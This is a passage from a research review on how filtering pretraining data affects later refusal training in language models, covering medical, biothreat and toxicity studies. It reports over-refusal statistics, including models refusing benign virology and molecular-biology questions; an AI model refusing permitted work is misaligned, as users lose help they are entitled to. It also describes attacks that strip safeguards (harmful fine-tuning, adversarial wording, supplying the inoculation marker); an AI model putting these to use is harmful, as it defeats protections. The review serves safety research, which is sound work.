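Reading the masked moves can't explain all of this. Marosi and Antal also trained chess models on games with no checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, almost as often as fully trained models did, so most of the skill came from learning the rest of chess. Medicine is less regular than chess, and nobody can work out the cause of botulism from general reading, so the comparison is loose. It does support the modest claim that a masked model can learn more about the masked material than its output shows.

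### What the probes add

Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtered models can tell medical text from other text. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on a model's activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. If **h** is the list of activations at some token, the probe computes

p(medical) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b))

and training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant b. If such a simple formula works, the distinction must already be present in the activations in a form that is easy to use. The researchers fitted probes on about two million labelled tokens and tried the layers of each model in turn. The filtered models did only marginally worse than the baseline. Small token-filtered models had the larger deficit, which shrank as the models grew.

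That fits the account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the document-filtered model also did well on the probe and still learned to refuse Alpaca questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering did the most harm to the probes in small models, yet a token-filtered model learned to refuse best. Success on the probe seems to be a poor predictor of how well refusal training will work.

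One reason may be that the probe gets much more help. Its labels tell it exactly which distinction to look for, and about three quarters of its text comes from academic papers, where medical language is dense. Refusal training has to find the distinction by itself from short consumer questions. (A separate probe found that token-filtered models were much worse than the baseline at telling one branch of medicine from another.)

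If a removal model refuses whatever looks unfamiliar, it should also refuse harmless questions on other subjects it has never read about, such as an obscure legal procedure or an invented board game. Asking it such questions would test this explanation more directly, but that doesn't seem to have been done. Everyday instruction sets like Alpaca probably contain few of these questions, so a low refusal rate on Alpaca doesn't rule the explanation out.

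If the account is right, the removal model has learned something closer to a knowledge refusal ("I don't know") than a safety refusal ("I shouldn't say"). Researchers often train the two separately. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes teaching both to ordinary models, one after the other. Models that learned safety refusals first had high rates of safety refusal but lost a good deal of general ability. Models that learned knowledge refusals first learned both kinds and kept their abilities. The two would be harder to separate in a filtered model, because the same unfamiliar words could trigger either one.

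### Why document filtering might do worse

Rathi and Radford report that the document-filtered model generalised poorly but don't explain it in detail. What follows is conjecture.

Leftover text is the likely explanation. A document-filtered model still reads medical words in the documents that get past the filter, so those words stay familiar. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated both methods on the same medical task and confirmed that document filtering leaves more behind. Their models had about a billion weights, and each method removed 20% of the training tokens. Compared with an unfiltered model, the loss on correct answers to medical questions, which measures how badly a model predicts them, rose by 1.27 under document filtering and by 3.04 under token removal.

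However, leftover text can't fully explain the result. The unfiltered baseline was trained on far more medical text than the document-filtered model, and it doesn't seem to have had the same problem with Alpaca. If only the unfamiliarity of medical words mattered, the document-filtered model should have fallen between the baseline and the removal model, but it did worse than both.

A model may be able to recognise a medical question either from its knowledge of the subject or because the words are unfamiliar. The baseline has the knowledge, and the words are unfamiliar to the removal model. The document-filtered model may have lost much of the knowledge without the words becoming unfamiliar enough to stand out. The loss-masked model had also lost its medical knowledge but still roughly matched the baseline, perhaps because its training data included complete medical documents. These may have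 been enough for it to learn which words belong together, even if it can't produce accurate statements about them, whereas the document-filtered model mostly encountered those words in passing.

The evidence fits poorly with another possibility, that document filtering removes so much harmless text that ordinary requests start to look unfamiliar too. Glarou and Jaggi found that their document-filtered models predicted ordinary text slightly better than unfiltered ones, and Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model held up on non-medical exams.

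The form of the refusal clearly matters. With a single refusal token, the document-filtered model rarely refused Alpaca questions, so it could distinguish the two sets of questions well enough to avoid most of those refusals. One guess is that a lightly trained model first becomes more inclined to refuse in general and only later learns when to refuse. A new token with no other uses may be easier to tie to a specific trigger than an ordinary English sentence. Kim and Kim's work on stock refusal sentences doesn't explain the difference, because a single refusal token is just as fixed as a stock sentence.

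If something like this is right, the failure comes more from the training recipe than from a permanent gap in the model, and a developer might fix it with more ordinary examples or a longer training run. That seems more likely than not, because the result changed so much with the format, but nobody has tried either fix.

### How much depends on the refusal examples

An experiment with an ordinary model gives some idea of how much the refusal examples themselves matter. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee took the open model OLMo-3 7B after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. They tracked seven behaviors, including using bold text, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests. For each behavior, they ranked the training examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

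For most habits, removing the examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing examples at random. The model kept saying "your feelings are valid" after the researchers removed the tenth of the data that seemed most responsible, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like that phrase. Refusal, however, fell when they removed the relevant examples. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out the other habits to varying degrees but did not raise refusal. Refusal came back when they added the top quarter of refusal-related examples to the coding data.

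Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these habits were already part of a general assistant persona in the model, which almost any chat-style training will bring out, whereas fine-tuning actually teaches refusal. The evidence is rough, because their shortened training produced a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time and they studied one model.

Still, it suggests that developers have a good deal of control over refusals through their choice of examples, and that a filtered model won't start refusing just because it has become an assistant. Rathi and Radford's chat models fit the second point, since they answered medical questions with nonsense before refusal training. Rosser and Lee didn't measure how refusals carry over to subjects missing from the examples, where the contents of pretraining would matter most.

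### From medicine to biothreats

The medical result is hard to apply to biothreats mainly because every medical question, in both refusal training and the test, called for a refusal. The models therefore never had to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. Rathi and Radford state that they only need the model to refuse "a question it does not have an answer to". A developer worried about biothreats needs a model that refuses more selectively, because most questions about viruses deserve an answer.

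A rule based on unfamiliarity could still work if the filter removed exactly the hazardous material, because only hazardous material would then be unfamiliar. Existing biothreat filters are much less precise. About half of the documents that the EleutherAI blocklist flagged in testing were not biothreat proxy material, so a model that refused everything the filter removed would refuse a lot of harmless biology. Because O'Brien and colleagues kept documents with just one blocked term, some pathogens' names may still be familiar to the model.

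Token removal might do better, but it would need a classifier that can distinguish hazardous virology from the rest of virology, whereas the medical classifier only had to recognise a topic. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that features from small models may not be fine-grained enough for harder subjects. But they found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. That would make the virology classifier easier to build, if experts can agree on which sentences are hazardous.

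Even with a good classifier, removal could damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The medical filter was most likely to affect biology, and in Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, the loss on biology questions rose by 1.01 under token removal and by 0.44 under document filtering. If models tend to refuse questions about unfamiliar subjects, a removal model might start to refuse some ordinary biology questions. The refusal test had no separate set of biology questions, and a low refusal rate on Alpaca wouldn't reveal the problem.

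Everyday wording causes the opposite problem. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three kinds of filtered model took "cold" to refer to temperature, and the document-filtered one put the dividing line at 40°F. They had learned the word but not its medical sense. A request to make flu spread more easily between people also consists of familiar words, so a model that refuses only when the wording is unfamiliar might answer it, while refusing a harmless question full of technical terms. Unfiltered commercial models may have a related weakness, since *BioSecBench-Refusal* concluded that surface wording triggers most refusals in biology.

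Anthropic and the EleutherAI team both used the filtering method that did badly in medicine. This only weakly suggests that the filtered biothreat models would over-refuse after refusal training, because the problem mostly disappeared with a refusal token and the biothreat filters removed much less. The EleutherAI blocklist removed 8% to 9% of documents, about half the share that the medical filter removed. Removing less leaves the model knowing more of the surrounding field, which should help it recognize what a question is about, but it also leaves more hazardous vocabulary looking ordinary to the model. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

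Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering and later safeguards can strengthen each other. Their results support this for token removal in a field where every question calls for a refusal, but not yet for the filters that developers have tried on biothreat data.

### Safety training on filtered biology models

Nobody appears to have published a study of refusal training on the released EleutherAI models, or on any other language model pretrained on real text without biothreat data. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on refusals, but it uses an invented medical world. After fine-tuning, even the models pretrained without instructions for causing harm refused direct harmful requests.

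The closest work on real biology is the EleutherAI team's use of circuit breaking on some of its filtered models. Circuit breaking raises a similar difficulty to refusal training. It has to disrupt the model's processing of hazardous text and spare the rest, so it depends on the model representing the two differently. If filtering blurred that difference, circuit breaking should damage general ability more in a filtered model than in an unfiltered one.

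The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists the scores needed to check this. Some of the models were trained with both circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training so that the safeguard holds up under attack.

| Pretraining data | Test | No safeguard | Circuit breaking | Circuit breaking and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
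| Unfiltered | WMDP-Bio, robust | 42.97% | 29.49% | 27.42% |
| Strong filter in pretraining, weak in annealing | WMDP-Bio, robust | 33.99% | 25.46% | 29.95% |
| Strong filter throughout | WMDP-Bio, robust | 35.37% | 25.00% | 27.76% |
| Unfiltered | MMLU | 44.92% | 43.61% | 42.73% |
| Strong filter in pretraining, weak in annealing | MMLU | 44.82% | 41.45% | 43.52% |
| Strong filter throughout | MMLU | 43.21% | 39.45% | 42.08% |

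Circuit breaking alone reduced the filtered models to chance on the biothreat proxy questions. They also lost 3.4 and 3.8 points on MMLU, compared with 1.3 for the unfiltered model, as one would expect if filtering had left them less able to distinguish harmful from harmless text. When adversarial training was added, the filtered models lost less than the unfiltered model, 1.3 and 1.1 points compared with 2.2.

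The table has only one model per cell, and two closely related methods gave opposite results, so it is not good evidence that filtering makes a model harder to safeguard selectively. It does show that a filtered biology model can still respond to safety training aimed at the subject it hardly read about. MMLU is a coarse measure of the side effects because it covers dozens of subjects, and a model could lose most of its ordinary virology knowledge without the average changing much.

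## Telling hazardous questions from benign ones in the same field

A model that refuses a whole subject, as Rathi and Radford's medical models did, only has to recognise the subject. Biothreat refusals require a finer distinction, because hazardous and harmless questions about viruses involve much of the same vocabulary and background knowledge.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology topics by how much harm the information could do. Its most restricted group includes deliberately changing which species a virus can infect, while its unrestricted group includes host range as a textbook concept. Similarly, mutations that help a virus escape the immune system are in the most restricted group, while antigenic drift, the gradual change that makes flu vaccines go out of date, is unrestricted. The topics in each pair differ mostly in how specific and practical the answer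 would be, which a model can't determine from the vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues measured the overlap inside fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. They recorded each model's activations just before it answered questions from WMDP-Bio and from the virology section of MMLU, then reduced the activations to two dimensions. About 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions, so a rule that refused everything in that region would also refuse a lot of ordinary virology. The two sets may be easier to separate in the full activations, which have 5,120 dimensions.

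### What the selectivity score leaves out

A selectivity score is 1 minus the ratio of the benign refusal rate to the hazardous refusal rate. As an example, suppose a model receives 1,000 questions about viruses, of which 10 are hazardous. The last two columns below apply Lee and colleagues' refusal rates on open-ended questions to this example.

| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Benign virology refused | Selectivity | Hazardous refusals out of 10 | Benign refusals out of 990 |
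|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 94.7% | 48.2% | 0.49 | 9 | 477 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 87.9% | 30.1% | 0.66 | 9 | 298 |
| Unlearning | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Even at a selectivity of 0.66, about 97% of refusals would be of harmless questions, because these are much more common than hazardous ones. The unlearned model gets a perfect selectivity score while refusing almost nothing, so the score is informative only alongside the refusal rate on hazardous questions.

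### Distinctions inside a removed field

To test whether filtered models could still tell neurology from infectious disease, Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on the models' activations, using medical preprints from medRxiv. All the models were about equally good at separating either field from non-medical text. Token-filtered models were substantially worse than the unfiltered baseline at separating the two fields from each other, and also worse than document-filtered models.

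They conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects. A developer who filtered out all of virology and then wanted the model to refuse only the hazardous part would need that kind of control. Hazardous and benign virology are probably harder to tell apart than neurology and infectious disease, which have fairly different vocabularies.

However, a biothreat filter is meant to remove only hazardous material. If it did so perfectly, the model would only need to tell removed material from retained material, which filtered models did well. The probe result matters to the extent that the filter also removes benign virology, as the imprecise EleutherAI blocklist did.

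The result also suggests a trade-off between token and document filtering. Token filtering made it easier than document filtering did to teach models to refuse medicine as a whole, but it did more damage to their ability to make distinctions within medicine. A developer who wants selective refusals might therefore prefer document filtering, even though it did worse in the main medical experiment.

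I wouldn't put too much weight on any of this.

The subfield probes used models with 61 million weights, about a thirtieth the size of those Rathi and Radford trained to refuse. The deficit might shrink in larger models, as it did on the broader probe for medical text.

### Training a model on the answers it must refuse

Lee and colleagues call their marker method token inoculation. They began with extra pretraining on 5,000 papers from the WMDP-Bio collection and 10,000 Wikipedia texts. They scored each sentence in the papers by how much closer its wording was to laboratory manipulation than to clinical medicine, and put the marker before the highest-scoring 40.5% of sentences.

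They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, each followed by the marker and then the answer, and on 500 of those questions with a refusal and no marker. The developer never supplies the marker to ordinary users, so the model refuses by default. For comparison, they gave another copy of Qwen2.5-14B ordinary refusal training, without the hazardous answers.

In the multiple-choice version, the model with ordinary refusal training refused 97 of 166 virology questions (58%), and the token-inoculated model refused 33 (20%). The gap was smaller when the questions were open-ended. Those figures come from a single training run for each method.

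Ordinary refusal training also gave very uneven results. Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept. Across three runs on Qwen2.5-14B, token inoculation averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.03, while ordinary refusal training averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.35. On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, ordinary refusal training came close to token inoculation, averaging 0.76 against 0.79.

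Token inoculation also left the model sensitive to surface cues. When the researchers typed the marker into a question as ordinary text, which the model processed as five unrelated fragments, refusals of virology questions rose from 25.3% to 77.7%. Refusals of hazardous questions rose from 86.3% to 97.3%, so selectivity fell from 0.71 to 0.20. Lee and colleagues count this as a security success because an outsider who types the marker gains nothing, but it also means that a few odd characters made the model refuse most virology questions.

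The main comparison is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem, because the study has no filtered model. Both copies of Qwen2.5-14B started with the same knowledge of biology, and one still refused more than half the virology questions. That copy's over-refusal came from how the researchers trained it, not from missing pretraining data. A filtered model might over-refuse more, or about as much.

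### The randomised intervention

Lee and colleagues based the rank correlation of 0.54 between selectivity and retained knowledge on runs that varied the share of correct training answers. They did five runs at each of five levels, from 30% to 100%, and held the refusal and ordinary examples constant. They measured retained knowledge as accuracy on hazardous questions when the marker was present. They dropped one of the 25 runs under a rule that excluded models refusing too few hazardous questions or too many virology questions.

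This correlation uses each run's final accuracy, but the researchers randomised only the share of correct training answers. Some runs may have gone better by chance, which could have improved both accuracy and selectivity. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 15 runs and answers of several sentences, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with final accuracy and 0.52 with the randomised share. The second correlation is the better test of cause and effect, and it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

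It is also unclear how much the intervention changed the models' knowledge. In the main version, each marked answer was a single letter. With four options, 30% correct is barely above the 25% expected by chance, so the runs at the low end learned to give nearly random letters after the marker. A model can learn to do that without forgetting much virology. Selectivity may have risen more because the correct answers gave the model a better signal to attach its refusals to than because its knowledge improved.

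The result makes it more plausible that a filtered model would struggle to refuse selectively, but it is far from showing this, because the intervention changed only the fine-tuning answers of models pretrained on unfiltered text. Nobody has tested marking the text from the start of pretraining, a related gap listed in the paper's limitations section.

The study points to a practical drawback of filtering. If training on the hazardous answers is the best way to get selective refusals, a developer can't use that method on a filtered model without restoring some of the removed knowledge.

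But token inoculation is a poor substitute for filtering when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who controls the model can supply the marker. With the marker, the model scored 80.4% on WMDP-Bio, slightly above the original chat model's 79.2%. Lee and colleagues list this weakness in open-weight releases among their limitations, along with their reliance on keywords to score hazard.

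### When over-refusal costs little

The best reply in defense of filtering is that refusing a benign question does little harm if the model would have answered it badly. After a refusal, the user knows to look elsewhere, while a bad answer may mislead them. On this view, a filtered model doesn't need to tell hazardous questions from benign ones in a field it never learned.

Lee and colleagues' results give this reply some support even in an unfiltered model. The original chat model answered only 34.3% of the open-ended virology questions correctly. After ordinary refusal training it refused 48.2% of them, but its share of correct answers fell by only 12.6 points, to 21.7%. If the training didn't change its other answers, about three quarters of the refusals replaced answers that would have been wrong. (The judge compared each answer with a reference, so some of the "wrong" ones may still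 have been partly useful.)

The reply fails when refusals spread to subjects the model does know. In a chat version of the multiple-choice test, the token-inoculated model refused 20.4% of general biology questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 89.6% to 66.4%. It would probably have answered nearly all of the refused questions correctly. Filtered models would have the same problem, since O'Brien and colleagues found that theirs kept most of their general knowledge.

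The more precise the filter, the weaker the argument that over-refusal does little harm in a filtered model. A precise filter leaves ordinary virology intact, so the model can still give useful answers that over-refusal would withhold. If the filter removes ordinary virology too, over-refusal does little further harm, but only because the model has already lost those answers.

The reply also fails when a model can look up what it doesn't know. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which six models could search for and read papers. The question was about a chemical method for removing human cells from patient samples to make infections easier to detect by sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five models answered, and a molecular biologist graded the best reports at 85%. A model trained without much virology might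 have managed a decent report too, so refusing could have denied the user useful help.

### Grading refusals by risk

Biology refusal tests increasingly grade questions by risk instead of treating them all alike. One such test is BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues built at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each went through three rounds of review.

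| Tier | Prompts | Example topics | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading DNA-order screening, acquiring controlled pathogens illegally | Nobody except researchers who test the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | General virus engineering, isolating viruses from the environment | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Virus life cycles, epidemiology, cell biology | Everyone |

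A general-access model should refuse the first two tiers and answer the third. Ten of the 24 themes in the third tier are deliberately close to the boundary, including how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. They counted a block by the developer's external filters as a refusal and used three other language models to judge the remaining replies.

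Refusal rates on the hazardous tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such over-refusals mainly to judgement errors near the boundary.

The detailed results mostly support this. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 close-to-boundary prompts (38%) and 10 of the other 84 benign prompts (12%). Its selectivity is about 0.75 on all the benign prompts, but about 0.6 on only the close-to-boundary ones. A selectivity score therefore depends heavily on which benign questions a test includes, and a filtered model that looked selective on general biology might look much less selective on virology.

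Stricter refusal doesn't always increase over-refusal. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate of answering benign ones barely changed. Over-refusal can also be worse than the original results suggest. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of benign prompts in October and about 57% in early November.

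BioTIER is limited as a test of fine distinctions. It has only six close-to-boundary virology prompts, so a single prompt changes the refusal rate on that theme by 17 percentage points. Its benign prompts also tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so a model might partly separate them by style. *RefusalBench* controls for style better, with 141 matched prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group share the same framing but differ in biological risk. A filtered model that refused based on style or a few unfamiliar words would have trouble with this test.

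A model that knows biology doesn't necessarily do well on tests of telling hazardous questions from benign ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, warns that safeguards triggered by wording can miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file.

### Filtered models on BioTIER

Marshall and colleagues recommend removing Catastrophe Avoidance material from pretraining data and also training models to refuse requests for it. They leave the second tier in the data for verified researchers. A filter that followed this advice would have to separate two kinds of hazardous biology, a much finer distinction than the EleutherAI blocklist made. The model would also retain a good deal of virology to base its refusals on.

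The 52 models scored on BioTIER include some commercial models with some filtering, but none of the research models built to test filtering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company removed certain harmful CBRN data before pretraining these two open models. They refused 47.1% and 37.1% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, the two highest rates among the open models. The larger one answered at least about 98% of the benign prompts. Its selectivity was roughly 0.96, although it answered more than half of the hazardous prompts.

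These scores show that models trained on partly filtered data can still refuse fairly selectively, but they don't isolate the effect of filtering, because neither model has an unfiltered version to compare. The filtering also may not have removed much knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved several biology datasets. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in the same way.

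GPT-4o is also in the panel, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) confirms that OpenAI filtered the model's training data for CBRN hazards. The GPT-4 models refused only about 11% to 26% of the hazardous prompts. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss, so the large difference in refusals probably comes mostly from later safety training.

If someone did score a strongly filtered model on BioTIER, they would need to read the replies as well as the totals. The judges count a reply as a refusal if it gives generic or loosely related information instead of what the user requested, so a filtered model could be scored as refusing just because its replies are vague. The judges also don't check accuracy, so a confident but made-up reply would count as an answer.

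BioTIER's totals also combine a model's own refusals with blocks by external filters, and the two can differ. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the external classifiers turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading DNA-order screening, while the versions with full safeguards refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

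A developer can train an external classifier on the virology that was filtered out of the main model's training data, and so could get selective refusals without relying on the filtered model to tell hazardous questions from benign ones. This works only while the developer controls how people use the model, since anyone running released weights can leave the classifier out.

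## Why filtering out toxic text sometimes weakened safety training

Most of the evidence that filtering can weaken later safety training comes from studies of toxic language, not biology. Between 2023 and 2025, three groups published results from models pretrained on varying amounts of abusive or otherwise harmful text. All three found that models trained on less of it were in some way worse at detecting or avoiding it later. The size of the effect varied widely between tests, and only one group trained its models specifically to refuse harmful requests.

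### Filters that made toxicity harder to detect

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to study how the choice of data affects a model. For the toxicity experiments, they used Perspective API, a tool that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic, and removed every document that scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

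They measured how often each model continued a provocative prompt with toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and measured how well it classified new ones. The table gives their results for C4, a large collection of web pages, as average percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic generation |
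|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but also reduced toxicity detection by about 5%. Fine-tuning on the same labelled examples as the other models didn't fully make up for what the filter had removed.

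Most of the loss came from the tests where the unfiltered model also scored lowest. With the strictest filter, the score on the fourth round of DynaHate, a collection of adversarial hate speech, fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. If the same pattern holds for biology, a filtered model would have the most trouble with disguised or borderline requests and little trouble with obvious ones.

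The strictest filter also discarded 39% of the training data, which could have hurt the model whatever the text was about. Scores on unrelated question-answering tests fell by 2.7% on average. But lost data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Detection improved when Longpre and colleagues filtered out low-quality text instead, even though this removed more than half the data, and it also improved with the inverse filter.

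The study supports the worry that filtering makes a subject harder for a model to recognise. It doesn't test whether this also makes the model worse at refusing, because refusing a toxic request takes more than detecting toxic text, and these models had no refusal training.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. The model with no 4chan posts stands in for a filtered model, because they added toxic text instead of filtering it out.

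Their reasoning starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |**v***ᵢ* · **v***ⱼ*|

Here each **v** is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its direction completely with another. In a toy model that represented 12 features in four dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and adding data about the rare ones lowered their entanglement towards the average of roughly 0.8. Suppressing toxicity will also disturb any concepts entangled with it, so more toxic text should make toxicity easier to suppress cleanly.

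In the real models, the change in representation was small. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, to identify toxic statements. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The difference was clearer among the most accurate heads, which matter most for steering, a method that shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it writes.

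They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores on ToxiGen prompts, where lower is better and the maximum is 100.

| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
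| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The model with 4chan text started out more toxic than the model without it and ended up less toxic under every method. The benefit was less than two points with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. The refusal training in Rathi and Radford's medical experiment also used example answers. The benefit was about 11 points with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and about 20 with weak steering. The small effect with fine-tuning isn't surprising, because the data consisted of general instruction and code examples, not refusals.

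Some of the 4chan-trained model's low toxicity under strong steering may just reflect worse writing, because the steering damaged its ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the clean model's. Under weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary text about equally well, which makes the comparison fairer, and the gap in toxicity was still large.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful prompts, using a program that searches for wording likely to get a harmful reply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the one with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that training on toxic text made the model more robust.

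Rathi and Radford cite both studies as finding that less undesired content in pretraining can make correct refusals harder to elicit. That claim goes beyond what the experiments measured. Longpre and colleagues measured classification and toxic output, Li and colleagues measured mainly toxic output, and neither group counted refusals.

### What filtering did by itself

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) did train their models to refuse. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on a mixture of educational web pages, code discussions, mathematics and synthetic text. Two classifiers scored the web text from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. The scores covered a broad range of harms, including harassment, fraud, hacking and violence.

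Their full "safety pretraining" recipe combines filtering with several kinds of added text. They rewrote moderately unsafe documents (scores 1 to 3) to explain the risks and context. They turned the worst documents (scores 4 and 5) into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those conversations as articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, which let them steer the finished model away from passages where the tag was likely to appear.

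All the models had the same kind of training afterwards, with ordinary chat examples and refusals of harmful requests. Refusals made up about 10% of the mixture. The researchers measured attack success rates at three stages:

- Before any chat training, the standard model continued 44% of harmful prompts with harmful text, against 11% for the safety-pretrained model.
- After safety training, both had attack success rates near zero.
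- After a further round of fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems, the standard model's rate rose sharply, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only slightly.

The last step is called benign fine-tuning because the new examples contain nothing harmful. It can still weaken the model's refusals, which is a problem for any developer who releases the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it.

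The near-zero rates suggest that ordinary refusal training is enough for plainly worded harmful requests, whatever the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* found the same for direct requests when it compared the released safety-pretrained model with a standard model of the same size. But the three-stage comparison didn't include a model trained on filtered data alone, so it can't show whether filtering made refusals harder to learn.

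Maini and colleagues tested filtering alone after benign fine-tuning. Each row of the table from the third onwards adds something to the row above it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after benign fine-tuning | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
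| Plus refusal conversations | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% | about −12 points |

Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to attack. Every version that beat the unfiltered model had some material about harm put back into its pretraining data. The paper's headline reduction, from 38.8% to 8.4%, is therefore a result for the whole recipe and says very little in favour of filtering. (The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but by its own figures the rewritten text and the refusal conversations each contributed more.)

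Maini and colleagues attribute the five-point rise to the model's inability to learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. That is plausible. Lost general ability doesn't explain the rise, because the filtered and unfiltered models did about equally well on standard benchmarks (averaging 42.7% and 42.8%). But the comparison seems to rest on one model for each recipe, and five points could easily be within the variation between training runs. It also measures how well refusals survived later training rather than how well the model learned them.

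Adding text doesn't isolate the cause either. The rewritten documents give the model information about harmful subjects, which should help if filtering left it less able to recognise harm, but they also explain repeatedly why those subjects are harmful. The refusal conversations are essentially refusal training moved to an earlier stage. A filtered model given both might improve because it recognises harm better, or just because it has practised refusing for longer.

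The warning tags are the strongest sign that training on unsafe text can improve safety. They work only if the unsafe text stays in the training data, and adding them during pretraining gave the lowest attack success rate of all. Adding them only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. The tags resemble the marker that Lee and colleagues put before hazardous biology sentences, although they added theirs to a model that had already finished ordinary pretraining.

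Maini and colleagues tested over-refusal by giving each model 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. They concluded that safety pretraining didn't make the models less helpful, though they mention a modest drawback from over-refusal in their introduction. The test compares whole training recipes, so it doesn't measure how precisely a model refuses after filtering alone.

### Attacking the 1.7-billion-weight models again

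These results on toxicity seemed to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering biothreat text gave lasting protection. In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien's team therefore ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' chat models, one of which was a standard baseline. They describe the other only as trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, so it is unclear whether its pretraining also included the rewritten text and refusals.

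Few-shot attacks put examples of harmful compliance into the prompt to encourage the model to continue the pattern. Other attacks searched for adversarial wording or disturbed the model's activations. Fine-tuning attacks trained the model on 3,900 harmful examples. The researchers then tested the models on 250 new harmful requests.

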